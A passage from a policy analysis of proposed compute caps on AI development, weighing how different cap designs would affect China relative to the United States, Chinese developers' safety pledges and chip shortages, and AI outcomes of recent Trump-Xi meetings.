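Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the American companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into "lasting institutional barriers". This is the objection that matters most for compute caps. China's Ministry of Commerce had made a related complaint a few days earlier, while defending Chinese companies against accusations of distillation. It accused the United States of pursuing a "computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

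Neither was talking about a compute cap. Whether a cap would make China's disadvantage permanent depends on its design. Suppose the United States has 6 million H100-equivalents and China has 1 million, a ratio slightly more favorable to China than most of the estimates given earlier.

| Rule | United States | China | Ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 6 million | 1 million | 6 to 1 | 7 million |
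| Both cut by half | 3 million | 0.5 million | 6 to 1 | 3.5 million |
| Equal caps of 3 million, on the first day | 3 million | 1 million | 3 to 1 | 4 million |
| Equal caps of 3 million, once China reaches its cap | 3 million | 3 million | 1 to 1 | 6 million |
| Shared ceiling of 4 million, split by current holdings | 3.4 million | 0.6 million | 6 to 1 | 4 million |
| Shared ceiling of 4 million, split equally | 2 million | 2 million | 1 to 1 | 4 million |

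Zhang's objection best fits an agreement that cuts both countries' compute by half. Both would lose the same share, but China has little compute to begin with and could not catch up while the agreement lasted. If an important project needed 2 million chips, the United States could still carry it out, but China would have agreed not to have enough chips for it.

Under equal caps of 3 million H100-equivalents, the United States would give up exactly as much compute as it would by halving, but China would give up nothing and could triple its compute. Export controls would make this allowance hard to use. If Chinese factories could add 400,000 H100-equivalents a year, China would take five years to reach its cap. American companies would meanwhile have 3 million surplus chips, enough to fill China's allowance at once, but the US government would forbid the sale. So China could fairly object that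 equal caps would not be equal in practice.

If Washington did permit the sale, China would have little left to complain about. But the two countries would have 6 million H100-equivalents between them, only 14% less than with no cap. The arrangement would still halve the compute the United States could put into a single project, while tripling what China could. People who mainly fear what China would do with AI would hate this outcome, and people who mainly want to slow AI down would not get much from it.

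A shared ceiling fixes the total number of chips but leaves the two countries to argue over how to divide them. Dividing them by current holdings would favour the United States, while dividing them by population would favour China by about four to one and leave the United States with 800,000 chips. Once the two countries reached the ceiling, China could add a chip only if the United States gave one up.

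A compromise could start from current holdings and move gradually to an equal split, an approach climate negotiators call contraction and convergence. If the shift took ten years, about 143,000 H100-equivalents of the allowance would pass from the United States to China each year. China would have to trust the United States not to leave halfway through, after transferring only half of the agreed amount. Japan abandoned a 5 to 3 naval ratio within 13 years, so a permanent 6 to 1 compute ratio seems unlikely to last.

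The objection looks different if the cap applies to each company. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued in Global Times that audits and safety tests slow small competitors more than the leaders, who can easily afford them. A compute cap has the opposite effect, because it takes chips only from the largest companies. A cap of 1 million H100-equivalents per company would have limited OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at the end of 2025, but it would have limited a Chinese company only if it held nearly all of China's AI compute. A rule that froze every company at its current level would be much worse for Chinese developers.

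### What China would get without a deal

A freeze at a 6 to 1 ratio is less fair to China than equality, but Chinese leaders also have to weigh it against what would happen without a freeze. In three of Rhodium's four projections for 2030, China would do better without one. The exception assumes that the United States enforces strict controls and Chinese chip production grows slowly. Chinese officials should therefore refuse the freeze if they are confident in Huawei and consider it if they doubt that China can make enough chips.

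They also have to consider the danger of racing. The payoffs used earlier were 10 for winning alone, 2 for losing and 0 for a disaster. Suppose an unfair cap leaves China in a secure second place worth 3, with a 5% risk of disaster, while an uncapped race carries a 30% risk. The cap is then worth 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 to China. If China has a 10% chance of winning the race, racing is worth 0.7 × 2.8 = 1.96, so the cap is better. If it has a 50% chance, racing is worth 4.2 and is the better option. The two options are equal when China's chance of winning is about 26%.

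Strict American chip controls lower China's chance of winning, which should make a deal more attractive. But they also make Chinese officials suspect that any deal is another way to hold China back, and a deal they don't believe in is worth much less than 2.85.

### What Chinese developers have chosen and what they have lacked

Several Chinese developers have made safety promises, but none of these limits how much compute they may hold. Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This applies even if rivals carry on, though each company sets its own thresholds.

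In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed domestic commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to test their models for risks, keep dedicated safety teams, protect data and be more open about their safety work. These promises do not limit how much compute a company can use to train its models.

For most Chinese developers, the main limit has been access to chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In the technical report for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company acknowledges that its model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and says it plans to use more. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company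 would spend more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) it had planned for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that the shortage left Alibaba using most of its compute to serve customers, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to next-generation research. Alibaba's allocation is close to what the AI Futures Project wants the law to require of American companies. But Lin was complaining about it, and a company short of research compute will buy more as soon as it can. Slow progress caused by a shortage therefore shouldn't count as evidence that Chinese developers would accept a limit.

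The Chinese government has sometimes chosen to give up some compute. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. The purpose was to make them use Chinese chips, not to improve safety. Still, the instruction shows that Beijing will accept less computing power for a while if it sees a strategic reason, and that it can make its largest companies comply.

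Beijing may also restrict what those companies share. According to Hsu's *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic*, Chinese authorities have reportedly met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to some Chinese models. Such a rule would limit the models' distribution but not the companies' compute.

For now, the openness of Chinese models weakens any cap that binds only American companies. Global Times cites a spring 2026 Hugging Face report in which Chinese models made up 41% of the platform's downloads, more than American models. In the same article, Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences argues that nobody can exclude such a large supplier. If a cap made American models worse or more expensive, many customers could download a Chinese model the same day. Even if China later joined the cap, people would still have the models they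 had already downloaded.

### The meetings between Trump and Xi

The two governments can also talk directly. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Xi went to Washington in September. Before the second visit, Trump said he expected formal talks on AI. According to CGAIG, a research centre at Fudan University, China's foreign ministry replied that it was willing to work with Washington to carry out the "important consensus" the two presidents had already reached on the subject. The centre adds that even academic visits between the two countries had become "tricky and sensitive".

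In Washington the presidents reaffirmed the aim they had set in May, which Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre, describes as a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The visit's main result on AI was a hotline for incidents. The November meeting in Shenzhen dealt with human control of military decisions. Biden and Xi had agreed on a narrower version of this in 2024, that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

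Neither result limits compute. A country could keep people in charge of every weapon and still build as many data centres as it liked. The hotline is more relevant to a cap, which needs some way to settle suspicions quickly. A working hotline could shorten the period of days that an accused country has to explain itself under the draft by Scher and colleagues. It could also help with the false alarms that any inspection system would produce. But the two governments would have to agree to use it this way, and to tell each other much more about their chips than they do now.
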